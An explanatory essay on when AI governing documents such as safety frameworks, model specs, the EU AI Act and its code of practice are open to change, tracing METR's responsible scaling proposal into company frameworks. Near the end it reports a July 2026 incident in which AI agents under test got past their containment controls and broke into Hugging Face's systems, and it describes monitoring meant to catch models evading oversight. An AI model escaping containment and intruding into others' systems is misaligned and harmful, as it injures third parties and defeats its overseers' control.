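# When the documents that govern AI are open to change, and how a writer should divide effort between them and public opinion

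## What are governing documents, and when could they be open to change?

Governments and AI companies have spent the past few years writing rules for the most capable AI systems. Some are laws, and others are policies that a company writes for itself and can rewrite when it chooses. A *governing document* is any text of either kind that states what an AI developer or its models must or may do.

Companies publish two main kinds of governing document. A *safety framework* ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, a model that could help with a biological weapon would need stricter security before release. A *model behaviour document* sets out how a developer's models should act, for instance when a user asks for something harmful. Governments pass laws and issue executive orders. Codes of practice involve both, since a public body organises the drafting and companies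 choose whether to sign.

| Kind | Example | Who drafts it | Who can amend it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Company staff | The company's leadership or board approves a new version |
| Model behaviour document | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Company staff | The company publishes a new version |
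| Law | The European Union's AI Act | The European Commission in the EU; legislators and their staff in the US | The legislature passes an amending act; in the US a president or governor can veto it |
| Executive order | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI | Staff of the president or governor | The office-holder or a successor signs a new order |
| Code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, with comments from companies and civil society | The public body that convened the experts organises a review |

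### The life of a text

Most of these texts pass through similar stages. Someone with authority puts the subject on the agenda, the short list of matters that get serious attention. A small group writes a first draft. Outsiders may get to comment in a consultation, though a company doesn't have to hold one. An authority adopts the text, later revises it, and eventually repeals or replaces it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) shows the early stages unusually clearly. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Two dozen named experts reviewed the draft of March 2025. The project's leaders then collected wider comments through a feedback form and published the final version that June. The report offers principles that officials could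 use when they write a bill, but it endorses no bill and is not itself a governing document. It still shows how much depends on *access*, the route by which a writer's text reaches the people who hold the draft, since a named reviewer had a better route than someone filling in the form.

The last stage can come quickly. Executive Order 14110 dates from October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

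### The claim, and what would have to be measured

People who work on AI policy often claim that governing documents stay much the same for long stretches and then change a lot in a short time, while public opinion changes gradually. If both are true, a writer should save much of the effort aimed at drafters for the periods of rapid change, and spread the effort aimed at the public more evenly.

A document's *malleability* is how much a given amount of outside argument changes its wording at a given time. A *window* is a limited period in which malleability is well above its usual level. A document can change a great deal without being malleable in this sense, as when a company rewrites its whole framework but ignores every letter it receives.

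Public opinion includes two things that may change at different speeds. An *attitude* is what people think about an issue, such as whether AI needs more regulation. *Salience* is how important they think the issue is at the time, compared with others. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 31% described themselves as worried about generative AI and 27% as optimistic. These figures measure attitudes, but they don't show how many of the worried would put AI above housing or crime when they vote. A scandal could raise salience within days without changing attitudes. Opinion can also look steady because the effects of messages wear off. The *half-life* of a message is the time it takes for its effect on readers to fall by half. If half-lives are short, annual polls would miss a lot of the movement between them.

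A writer deciding where to put the next week of work needs a further quantity, *leverage*: the expected effect of one more unit of effort, counting how likely the change is, how much it matters and how long it lasts. Roughly,

leverage = chance of reaching the drafters × chance that they change the text × value of the change per year × years in force.

Suppose a company is rewriting its safety framework this month, and a good memo has a 20% chance of changing a clause if the drafting team reads it. A code of practice is under routine review, and the same memo would have a 2% chance of changing a clause there if read. The framework is ten times as malleable. But the writer knows nobody at the company and thinks the memo has a 5% chance of reaching the team, while she sits on the working group for the code and is sure the memo will be read there. She also expects the company to drop the changed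 clause after one year and the code to keep it for five. If each year in force is worth one unit, the memo's expected value is 0.05 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.01 for the framework and 1 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 for the code, so the code offers ten times the leverage despite being less malleable.

Either problem alone can make the framework worth less than the code. If she had a friend on the company's drafting team, the framework's value would rise to 0.20, twice that of the code. If the company then dropped the clause after three months, the framework's value would fall to 0.05, below the code's again, even though the drafters were just as receptive. An adopted provision's *durability* is how long it stays in force and people follow it.

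### Kingdon: streams and windows

Three bodies of political science help explain when a governing document becomes open to change. The best known comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis restate the theory, policymaking consists of separate streams of problems, policies and politics. The problem stream contains the conditions that people have come to believe need action. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often before anyone is ready to adopt them. The politics stream contains elections, turnover in office and the national mood.

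A window opens when the streams meet. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) say this happens when people pay close attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and the opportunity to choose it. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, draws on Kingdon to list what can open a window, including a new problem, a change of government or a shift in mood. A window can close because the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Some windows open on a predictable date, such as an election, and others follow a *focusing event*, a sudden and visible harm or near miss that draws attention to a problem.

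Attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch, so Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that solutions may have to exist beforehand. This is the most useful part of the theory for a writer because it is the argument for *prepared text*, which is wording and its justification written before the window opens so that drafters can use it at once. Kingdon called people who join a ready solution to a current problem "policy entrepreneurs". Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates visible entrepreneurs, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as academics and analysts. Most people who write about AI safety would fall in the hidden group.

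In Kingdon's original account, a policy window only gets a subject onto the agenda. Later scholars have stretched the framework to cover drafting and adoption, and a writer who applies it to the wording of a particular clause is relying on their extension.

Large changes to documents that nobody was paying attention to would count against the theory, as would evidence that drafters take up improvised wording as readily as wording that had been ready for years. But the theory is easy to defend against such evidence, because with a list of triggers as broad as the one above, anybody can find a window just before any change and a reason for its closing just before any failure. Paul Cairney argues that the theory's flexible metaphor, usually listed as a strength, is a weakness, and that most scholars who use it describe it superficially. A fair test has to identify the window before checking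 whether the document changed.

### Baumgartner and Jones: long calm, sudden lurches

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed *punctuated equilibrium* in 1993, taking the phrase from a theory of evolution in which species stay stable for long periods and then change quickly. In their version, specialists and interest groups normally manage an issue among themselves and adjust policy in small steps. Occasionally the issue enters general politics, where new participants redefine it, and policy changes abruptly.

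*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, argues that the same institutions produce both long periods of stability and sudden large changes. It attributes both to *friction*, the difficulty of turning public priorities into decisions. Somebody has to notice a problem, form a majority, and get past everyone who holds a veto. Pressure too weak to overcome this friction produces little or no change, but it accumulates, and once it is strong enough, the delayed changes happen all at once. A chart of yearly changes therefore shows a great many tiny changes, few medium-sized ones, and more enormous ones than a bell curve would predict.

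The evidence comes largely from budgets, where change is easy to measure. *Explaining Punctuations* covers US federal spending from 1947 to 2009 and reports that the large jumps are spread fairly evenly across the period. If AI documents behave like budget lines, each will open to change at its own time, rather than all during one general period of reform. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares the United States, Belgium and Denmark and finds that friction rises at later stages of the policy process in all three. This supports the idea that it is easier to get wording into a draft than into an adopted law, although the data cover the outputs of governments and don't track particular clauses.

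The theory predicts a pattern of change, but not when changes will happen. It would count against the theory if the sizes of amendments followed a bell curve, or if bodies with little friction changed as abruptly as bodies with a lot. "Punctuations" are also hard to count, because researchers have used different thresholds for them. One study of budgets used a 20% rise or a 15% cut. Rewritten safety frameworks have no obvious equivalent, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a large revision before looking at the record.

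### Critical junctures and path dependence

The third approach concerns why a choice made in a short period can matter for so long afterwards. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. They complain that other scholars use the idea loosely, and several of their corrections matter here.

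A juncture is specific to an institution. A national crisis can leave many institutions unaffected, and a single organisation can reach a turning point when there is no wider crisis. A period still counts as a juncture if people seriously considered an alternative and then kept the old arrangement, and leaving out these near misses biases the evidence. A study of AI should therefore include scandals after which nobody amended anything. The framework does not cover slow, cumulative causes, even if they end in a sudden tipping point, because there was no brief period when a decision mattered unusually much.

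Capoccia and Kelemen also offer a score for how critical a juncture was:

score = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − ln p₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

Here p₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, p₁ the probability after it, T₀ the length of the juncture, and T₁ the time from its end to the outcome. They mean the score as an aid to thought, and it works well as one, but they do not recommend calculating it for real cases. Suppose three months of drafting raise the chance that a clause will be in force five years later from 0.1 to 0.6. The score is about 1. If the outcome comes only three months after the drafting ends, the second factor is ln(1) and the score is zero, however receptive the drafters were. On this view, a company that reopens its framework every few months is doing routine revision and has no junctures.

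Path dependence explains the long aftermath. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term for processes in which each step makes the next step in the same direction more likely. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour, and the process repeats. The first draw raises the drawn colour's share from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point. Nobody can predict where the mixture will settle, but the early draws influence it most.

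Pierson argues that policies behave this way because people adapt to them. They learn the rules, build organisations around them and form expectations about what others will do, so switching gets harder each year. Politicians also give less weight to benefits that arrive after the next election, and designers often make rules hard to reverse to bind their successors. He extends the argument to beliefs, since people take in information that confirms their basic outlook on politics and filter out much of the rest. This provides a mechanism for the claim that public opinion changes slowly, at least for attitudes.

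Bommasani and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, arguing from the history of the internet that early governance choices can create lasting path dependencies. If so, the first version of a document should matter most, and later argument should achieve less. Easy and frequent reversals of early provisions would count against this prediction, and the quick revocation of Executive Order 14110 is one such case. So would what political scientists call layering, in which drafters keep the old rules and add new ones until the whole works differently, because layering doesn't require a window for change. It is still early to judge the prediction, because the first safety frameworks date only from 2023 and, as Capoccia finds in *Critical Junctures*, every definition of a critical juncture looks for causes in the distant past.

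### From governments to companies

All three theories came from studying governments: American federal policy for Kingdon and for Baumgartner and Jones, and party systems, welfare states and political regimes for much of the work on critical junctures. Applying them to a company's documents extends them, with some support from Capoccia and Kelemen, who list a corporation among the institutions that can have a critical juncture. But some of the forces that make public policy hard to change are weak inside a firm. Pierson points out that owners can usually remake their organisation as they choose, that lines of authority are clear, and that competition punishes mistakes in a way that politics seldom does.

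If that carries over to AI developers, their frameworks and behaviour documents should change more often than laws, in smaller steps, and with less lock-in. Windows would then matter less for company documents than for statutes, and a clause added to a company document would be easier to lose. Outsiders may also have less access, because a company can draft in private, whereas a legislature debates its bills in public. They may learn that a company's framework was open to argument only when the new version appears.

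## Is a document easiest to influence while it is first being drafted?

Many people in policy consider drafting the best time to make an argument, and outsiders who first hear about a company's new framework on the day it appears have missed it. This view could be right for several reasons. Drafters who haven't written anything yet have no wording to defend, but by publication they have argued for their text in front of colleagues and may have traded one clause for another. Few people work on a first draft, so a writer may need to persuade only two or three of them. Later drafters copy earlier ones because copying is quick and familiar wording seems safer. Companies also hire staff and build tests around the first set of categories. A team that tests models for help with cyberattacks will usually want cyberattacks to stay in the framework, which is Pierson's point about adaptation applied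 inside a firm.

Starting early has disadvantages too. Outsiders often don't know that anyone is drafting, and without a text to react to, their suggestions tend to be vague. Early wording must also survive more rounds of editing. Suppose a clause has a 30% chance of entering the first draft and a 70% chance of surviving each of three later drafts. Its chance of reaching the final text is about 10% (0.3 × 0.7³). A clause first proposed for the last draft, with a 10% chance of acceptance, is about as likely to reach the final text, even though the last draft is only a third as open to change.

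### What research on US regulations found

The best general evidence comes from US federal agencies, because their procedure separates private drafting from public comment. Agency staff develop a proposed rule, usually out of public view. The agency then publishes it, invites anyone to comment in writing, and either issues a final rule or drops the proposal.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules during the comment period, and that the influence of business grew with its share of the comments.

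Outsiders seem to have more influence earlier in drafting. In *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*, Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009) studied nearly 500 comments on 36 Department of Transportation rules. Each began with an advance notice, in which an agency asks the public questions before writing a proposal. Early commenters had a strong effect on what the agencies then proposed and helped to stop rules they didn't want.

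Besides submitting written comments, interested parties also contact officials privately at this stage. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, measured this private contact. She studied 19 rules that began with an advance notice and that seven transport-related agencies finished or withdrew between 2002 and 2005. Coders compared each notice with the agency's next document and recorded whether the agency had moved towards more regulation, less regulation or neither. They also recorded what each commenter had asked for, and counted a success when the two matched. Her team then telephoned the commenters, and 133 agreed to take part. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 said they had also spoken or written to officials privately.

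With other factors held constant, private contact raised the predicted chance of success from 58% to 82%. The result held when Yackee controlled for approaches to Congress, use of the courts, and whether people thought their written comment had made a difference. People with private contacts were also 62% more likely to have given officials wording for the rule. This fits the case for preparing text in advance, although the survey couldn't show that they had shared the wording through those contacts.

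The measure is crude, since a commenter who wanted one particular clause and got a general loosening counts as a success. The sample may also overstate the effect of early lobbying, because an agency that publishes an advance notice may be inviting influence. More importantly for the claim about first drafts, none of these three studies compares the two stages directly. Yackee says her findings can't settle whether the most important decisions come before publication.

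A newer study, *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), comes closer to a comparison. Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker used a language model to read more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed between 1995 and 2024. They compared each position in the letters with the proposed rule and with the outcome. Firms were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average letter writer to agree with the proposal, but only about 1.2 points more likely to agree with the provisions that the Commission adopted. Small investors disagreed with proposals more than others did, and their views most closely matched the Commission's decisions to drop a provision.

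These figures are what one would expect if firms gain their advantage in private and then lose most of it in public. But people wrote the letters after they had seen the proposal, so the figures would look the same if the Commission had agreed with firms from the start. Downing and his co-authors claim only alignment, not cause. They suggest that small investors succeed mainly at blocking because rewriting a published proposal is legally risky, while abandoning part of it is easy.

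Even if the early stage is the most open, environmental rules show that it can be open mostly to insiders. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, counted the contacts the Environmental Protection Agency had logged for 90 rules on toxic air pollution. The agency averaged 178 contacts with outside groups per rule before it published a proposal. Industry accounted for 84 informal contacts per rule, state regulators for nine, and public interest groups for 0.7. The agency had no duty to log these contacts, so the true numbers were probably higher.

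Outsiders can still influence a document after it is first drafted. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* examined comments on politically prominent rules and found that agencies agreed to 54% of requests for clarification but fewer than 40% of requests for substantive changes. Having several commenters raise the same point made no difference. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* collects evidence from five agencies and offices that comments do change rules. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations during the White House budget office's review of agency drafts and found that lobbying was associated with changes at that stage too, especially when only business groups lobbied.

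Who tries to influence a document may matter more than when they try. Pritchard, Guseva and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Rulemaking*, found that comments by academics had no statistically significant effect at any stage, while people who lobbied the SEC in person appeared to be influential. A writer the drafters don't know may therefore have no more influence by sending a letter early than by sending it late.

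These results are also hard to apply to AI companies, because part of the early advantage in US agencies comes from a legal rule. Wagner and colleagues explain that an agency that makes a major change after publication may have to issue a second proposal and take comments again, so it can be quicker to refuse the change and risk a lawsuit. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Another reason for the advantage does apply to companies, since they also draft informally. West (2009), in *Inside the Black Box*, suggests that people with different interests can adjust to each other more easily during informal drafting than after formal comment begins.

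### From ARC Evals' proposal to legal requirements

The clearest AI case began with ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and now calls itself METR. In September 2023 it published a proposal for a new kind of company policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks each developer to state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would have five parts:

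- limits, meaning the dangerous capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections that the developer needs at each level
- evaluations that catch early warning signs
- a response, which includes pausing development if protections can't catch up
- accountability, including outside criticism and no rushed or secret changes to the policy itself

METR also supplied sample language for each part, so this was fully prepared text. The text made an exception for a developer that thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted the alternatives. Such a developer could carry on, provided it told its staff, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe.

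Anthropic (2023) announced the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR published its page on the 26th. METR had been consulting several parties beforehand, and Anthropic thanked it for originating the framework that "inspired our approach". Any influence METR had on Anthropic's first draft was therefore in private, before there was a public proposal. Someone who discovered the idea on 26 September was too late to influence Anthropic's first version but had nearly three months before OpenAI published its own.

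*RSPs are pauses done right*, a post from October 2023, argued that responsible scaling policies could "live or die right now" depending on public support. That month, METR edited its page on these policies after readers worried that it seemed to offer them as a substitute for regulation. The new version made clear that METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. This is a small example of public comment changing a text within weeks. The change was a clarification, the kind that US agencies make most readily when commenters ask.

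Anthropic kept METR's basic logic but sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level had stricter requirements than the one before, and the system implicitly required a temporary pause in training if capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards. Anthropic left the fourth level undefined and promised to write it before any model reached the third. A first version can therefore leave the most important wording for later, and a writer with a proposal for the fourth level could have made it after September without losing influence.

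OpenAI followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would develop further only those that scored high or below. It credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and also presented the framework as a way of meeting voluntary commitments from July 2023.

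In May 2024, Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, based on "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

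Governments then made part of this compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories for a similar document. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own approach (OpenAI, May 2026). The new framework names METR's proposal as something the company drew on. In 2023, METR had hoped that voluntary policies would lead to regulation, arguing that they would give the world practice for later rules and a supply of experienced people to write them.

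| Document | What triggers action | What happens if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, September 2023 | Dangerous capabilities that evaluations detect | Pause capability improvements, with a possible exception for unsafe rivals |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels | Temporary pause in training more powerful models |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Four risk levels in four areas | No deployment above medium, no further development above high |
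| Google DeepMind's framework, May 2024 | Critical capability levels | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other precautions |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Thresholds for intolerable risk | No development or deployment at all |
| OpenAI's governance document, May 2026 | Risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | No deployment until further safeguards reduce the risk |

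Thresholds and matching safeguards survived every step, but the pause survived less fully. In the last document, the explicit consequence concerns deployment, and OpenAI gives no equivalent of its 2023 rule against further development above a stated level. That doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned the rule, since the document exists to meet legal minimums and the company's main framework exists alongside it. Still, drafters kept rewording the pause, which was the demanding part of METR's proposal, and companies later weakened some of their early promises outright.

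Copying is easier to see in single definitions. In December 2023 OpenAI put a model at the critical level for cybersecurity if, with tools, it could find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In May 2026 OpenAI defined its top cyber tier in nearly the same words, but replaced that phrase with "in many hardened real-world critical systems". The rest of the sentence, including an alternative about devising whole attack strategies from a high-level goal, barely changed. In the definition for biological threats, OpenAI kept two of the three original conditions and dropped the one about enabling anyone at all to create a known weapon.

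OpenAI kept its early wording in areas where the threat had stayed fairly well defined, but it started again on autonomy, where thinking had changed. In 2023 it had defined the critical level of autonomy by whether a model could survive and replicate on its own, steal its own weights or conduct AI research without people. By 2026 it had a new scheme for loss of control, with tiers based on expert-level work and the ability to evade monitoring, and it called most of these tiers exploratory.

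OpenAI's 2023 framework also created a Safety Advisory Group to advise the company's leadership, and in 2026 the group was still making recommendations on whether risks were acceptable. This is consistent with staff and procedures growing around a first draft, although a single company is weak evidence.

### Two European texts

The EU's AI Act looks at first like a strong counterexample, because an important chapter was added after the first draft. The proposal that the European Commission published in April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by their use, banning a few uses and placing heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring or credit scoring. It had no chapter for general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions for many different purposes. The final Act of 2024 has one, and it is the most important part for people worried about the most capable AI systems.

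The reopening began before the release of ChatGPT, which usually gets the credit for it. The EU's member governments, meeting in the Council, were already discussing general-purpose systems in late 2021. They agreed their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they had negotiated nearly all of it beforehand. That position extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details for the Commission to settle later. ChatGPT's success then made the subject urgent. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 contained a full set of duties for "foundation models". In the final negotiations that autumn, France, Germany and Italy pushed for companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The December compromise put lighter duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models with "systemic risk", which the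 Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

One clause in the AI Act was missing from the first draft, but its wording lasted once it was added. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not require developers of general-purpose models to publish information about training data. In 2023 Parliament required developers of generative models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training material. The final Act kept those three words and widened the duty to cover all the content used to train a general-purpose model.

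The original claim could still hold if 2023 is treated as the first drafting of the general-purpose chapter, when drafters were open to argument because no chapter existed. This is a fair defense, and it suggests tracking individual provisions, since legislators can add a new subject to an old law at any time. But it also makes the claim harder to refute, because anyone can call a late change the first draft of something. To be useful, the claim has to define in advance what counts as a new subject. The Act's original structure helps somewhat, because the Commission's tiers for particular uses remained in the final text and legislators added the new chapter beside them, a pattern political scientists call layering.

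The Code of Practice gives a better test because its drafters published several complete versions within eight months. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand participants could comment. The first draft appeared in November 2024, the second in December, the third in March 2025 and the final version in July 2025.

The duty to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" was in the first draft and remained in the last. Participants argued about what the framework should contain, but the basic idea, familiar from company policies since 2023, was never seriously at risk of being dropped. The list of risks that companies must assess changed more. The first draft named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.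 By the third draft, companies had to assess only four. Automated research was no longer a separate category, and discrimination had moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, but the final version kept the four.

So four months after the first draft, people could still change which risks every signatory had to address. The change reduced what the code required of companies, which fits the American finding that businesses do well in open comment processes. But the experts may have narrowed the list on legal grounds, without any prompting from lobbyists. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination by an algorithm doesn't depend on advanced capabilities.

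The surviving list soon shaped OpenAI's work, and the company's 2026 document uses the same four categories. One of them, harmful manipulation, resembles the persuasion category in OpenAI's 2023 framework, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from that framework's tracked risks in 2025. The category returned with the EU code, and OpenAI describes its approach to it as exploratory. It therefore did not last continuously from 2023 to 2026, even though a version of it appears in both years' documents.

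### Matching words and real influence

When a proposal and a later document agree, the drafters may have read the proposal, they may have already wanted the same thing, or both documents may draw on the same earlier source.

Suppose Yackee's estimates are right, and private contact raised the chance of success from 58% to 82%. Then about seven in ten (58 divided by 82) of the people who made contact and got what they wanted would have got it anyway, and would be wrong to credit the contact. The true effect could be smaller if lobbyists mainly call officials they expect to agree with them. An agency can also propose a stricter rule than it wants so that it can give way later, which makes commenters look more powerful than they are.

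A match between a memo and a later framework is stronger evidence of influence when the match was unlikely to occur otherwise. Suppose a writer thinks there is a 20% chance that her memo changed a framework. If it did, there is a 90% chance that its main idea appears in the new version. If it didn't, there is still a 60% chance, because the idea is popular. Seeing the idea there should raise her estimate only to about 27%. Now suppose the memo had instead proposed an odd detail, such as a 17-day deadline for a report, with a 50% chance of appearing if the memo changed the framework and a 2% chance otherwise. Seeing the 17-day deadline should raise her estimate to about 86%.

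Matching arbitrary numbers are therefore good evidence that one document drew on another. OpenAI's 2026 definition of severe harm includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. California's law has the same two figures. OpenAI is unlikely to have arrived at both independently, and it states that it wrote the document to comply with that law.

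METR's proposal has no number of that kind, but it does have a distinctive subject, which is whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. METR studied this ability and treated it as one of the main dangers a policy should cover. Anthropic thanked METR particularly for help with evaluations of autonomous capabilities, and OpenAI's critical level for autonomy in 2023 included a model that could survive and replicate in the wild. This is better evidence of influence than the general idea of thresholds, but it isn't conclusive, because METR itself says that several companies had already promised to test their models for self-replication, in commitments the White House announced.

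Acknowledgements are some evidence of who influenced a document. Drafters know what they read, and Anthropic had no obvious need to credit a small nonprofit. But drafters also have reasons to cite respectable outsiders. Downing and colleagues found that the Securities and Exchange Commission's final rules cited experts' letters far more often than the experts' success would predict. The Commission seems to have used the letters to explain decisions it had reached on other grounds. OpenAI's mention of METR in 2026, in a sentence that also credits unnamed industry best practices, might be a similar courtesy.

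Counting matches can also understate influence, because a successful argument against a clause leaves no wording to match. In Yackee's data, private contact raised the chance of success by 41 points among rules that agencies later withdrew, against 18 points among rules that they finished. She treats the difference as suggestive because the withdrawn group had only seven rules, but a search for borrowed wording would miss those cases.

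A record of drafters changing their minds would be better evidence, such as an early private draft, a dated memo and a later draft that moved towards the memo. It would be stronger still if the drafters had considered other changes and not made them. Companies rarely publish such material. The Code of Practice comes closest, with three public drafts, but it is easier to see what the experts changed than which comments persuaded them.

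METR very probably influenced Anthropic's first policy, since Anthropic named it as the inspiration and the two had been in contact before publication. The case that METR influenced OpenAI's first framework is weaker, because by December 2023 OpenAI could also draw on Anthropic's example and the White House commitments. By the time of the European code, so many people had worked on the idea that nobody can say how much of the result depended on METR's original page. Politicians in California and Britain were also discussing responsible scaling before that page appeared, according to METR's own footnotes. Some policy of this kind would probably have emerged without METR, though perhaps later, and perhaps without a written promise to pause.

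## Does a crisis open a document to revision?

A crisis could help an outsider by prompting the drafters to revise a document and by making them listen to outside arguments more than usual while they do. Only the second effect is malleability, and a company can rewrite its rules after an accident without listening to outsiders any more than before. The revision could also make the rules either stricter or looser, since people who think the old rules were too strict can use a crisis as well.

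### What disasters have done to laws

Much of the research on focusing events goes back to the political scientist Thomas Birkland. His *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms, or nearly harms, a particular place or group, and that policymakers and the public learn about at practically the same time. The timing matters because the organisations that usually manage an issue among themselves get no head start in explaining what happened.

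Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and their effects differed a lot. A community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for safer building and more research. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress mostly talked about relief. On oil spills, Congress had argued over liability for more than a decade without agreeing on a comprehensive law. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of March 1989 ended the deadlock, and Congress, which had plenty of earlier bills to work from, passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

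In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland asked when such changes involve learning. For that to happen, an event has to draw attention, groups have to mobilise, people have to discuss what caused the harm and what would prevent it, and someone with authority has to adopt a policy that reflects the discussion. The process can stop at any step. Birkland found clearer learning in aviation security than in hurricane policy. Aviation security specialists had already developed proposals after earlier bombings and crashes. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he warned that organisations often publish "lessons learned" soon after a disaster mainly to show that they are doing something. A company's post a month after an accident could be such a document, so it matters whether anything binding follows.

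Gun laws provide good evidence on the direction of change. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers more than 20,000 gun bills and about 3,200 enacted laws from the 50 US states between 1989 and 2014. It compares what a state's legislature did in the year after a mass shooting with what that legislature did in other years and what other states did at the same time. The comparison is fairly convincing because legislators can't predict where or when a shooting will happen, so without the shooting, the state should have passed laws similar to those of other states.

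A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the next year by 15%, or two or three bills on top of an average of about 16. When Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. When Democrats controlled it, the researchers found no significant effect on laws in either direction, although a modest effect could be hard to detect in data like these.

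So a campaigner for stricter gun laws in a Republican state would have been right that a shooting made the law easier to change, but the changes would have loosened it. A company's leaders are in the same position as the majority party in a legislature. If they already want stricter safeguards, an accident gives them a reason to pay for them. If they think the existing rules are too costly, they can say the accident proved those rules don't work and replace them with vaguer ones.

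### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next four months, OpenAI announced several changes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Text or practice? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | Practice |
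| 7 August | Paused work on Astra, an unreleased model, that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Practice, under existing rules |
| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework and wider monitoring of models | Promise of new text, plus practice |
| 28 September | Called for safety documentation before frontier training continues | Initial guidelines |
| 29 October | Published a new Model Spec | New text |
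| 16 November | Announced agreements with four outside assessors | Practice |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards from training to release | Account of practice |

The August announcement came in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It also described changes it had already made, including stronger isolation for programs that models write and a monitoring system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. An organisation that only wanted to look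 busy would probably have chosen steps that used less computing and caused less delay.

OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but it appears not to have published the promised new version by early December. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new framework between 7 October and 9 November, and the 18 November post explains the company's safeguards but isn't a new edition of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't yet compare the old and new wording, or tell whether outside arguments changed it.

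In September, OpenAI proposed what might become part of the new rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model receives rewards for its results) continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and regulators in aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. A company that has published only initial guidelines can depart from them without amending anything.

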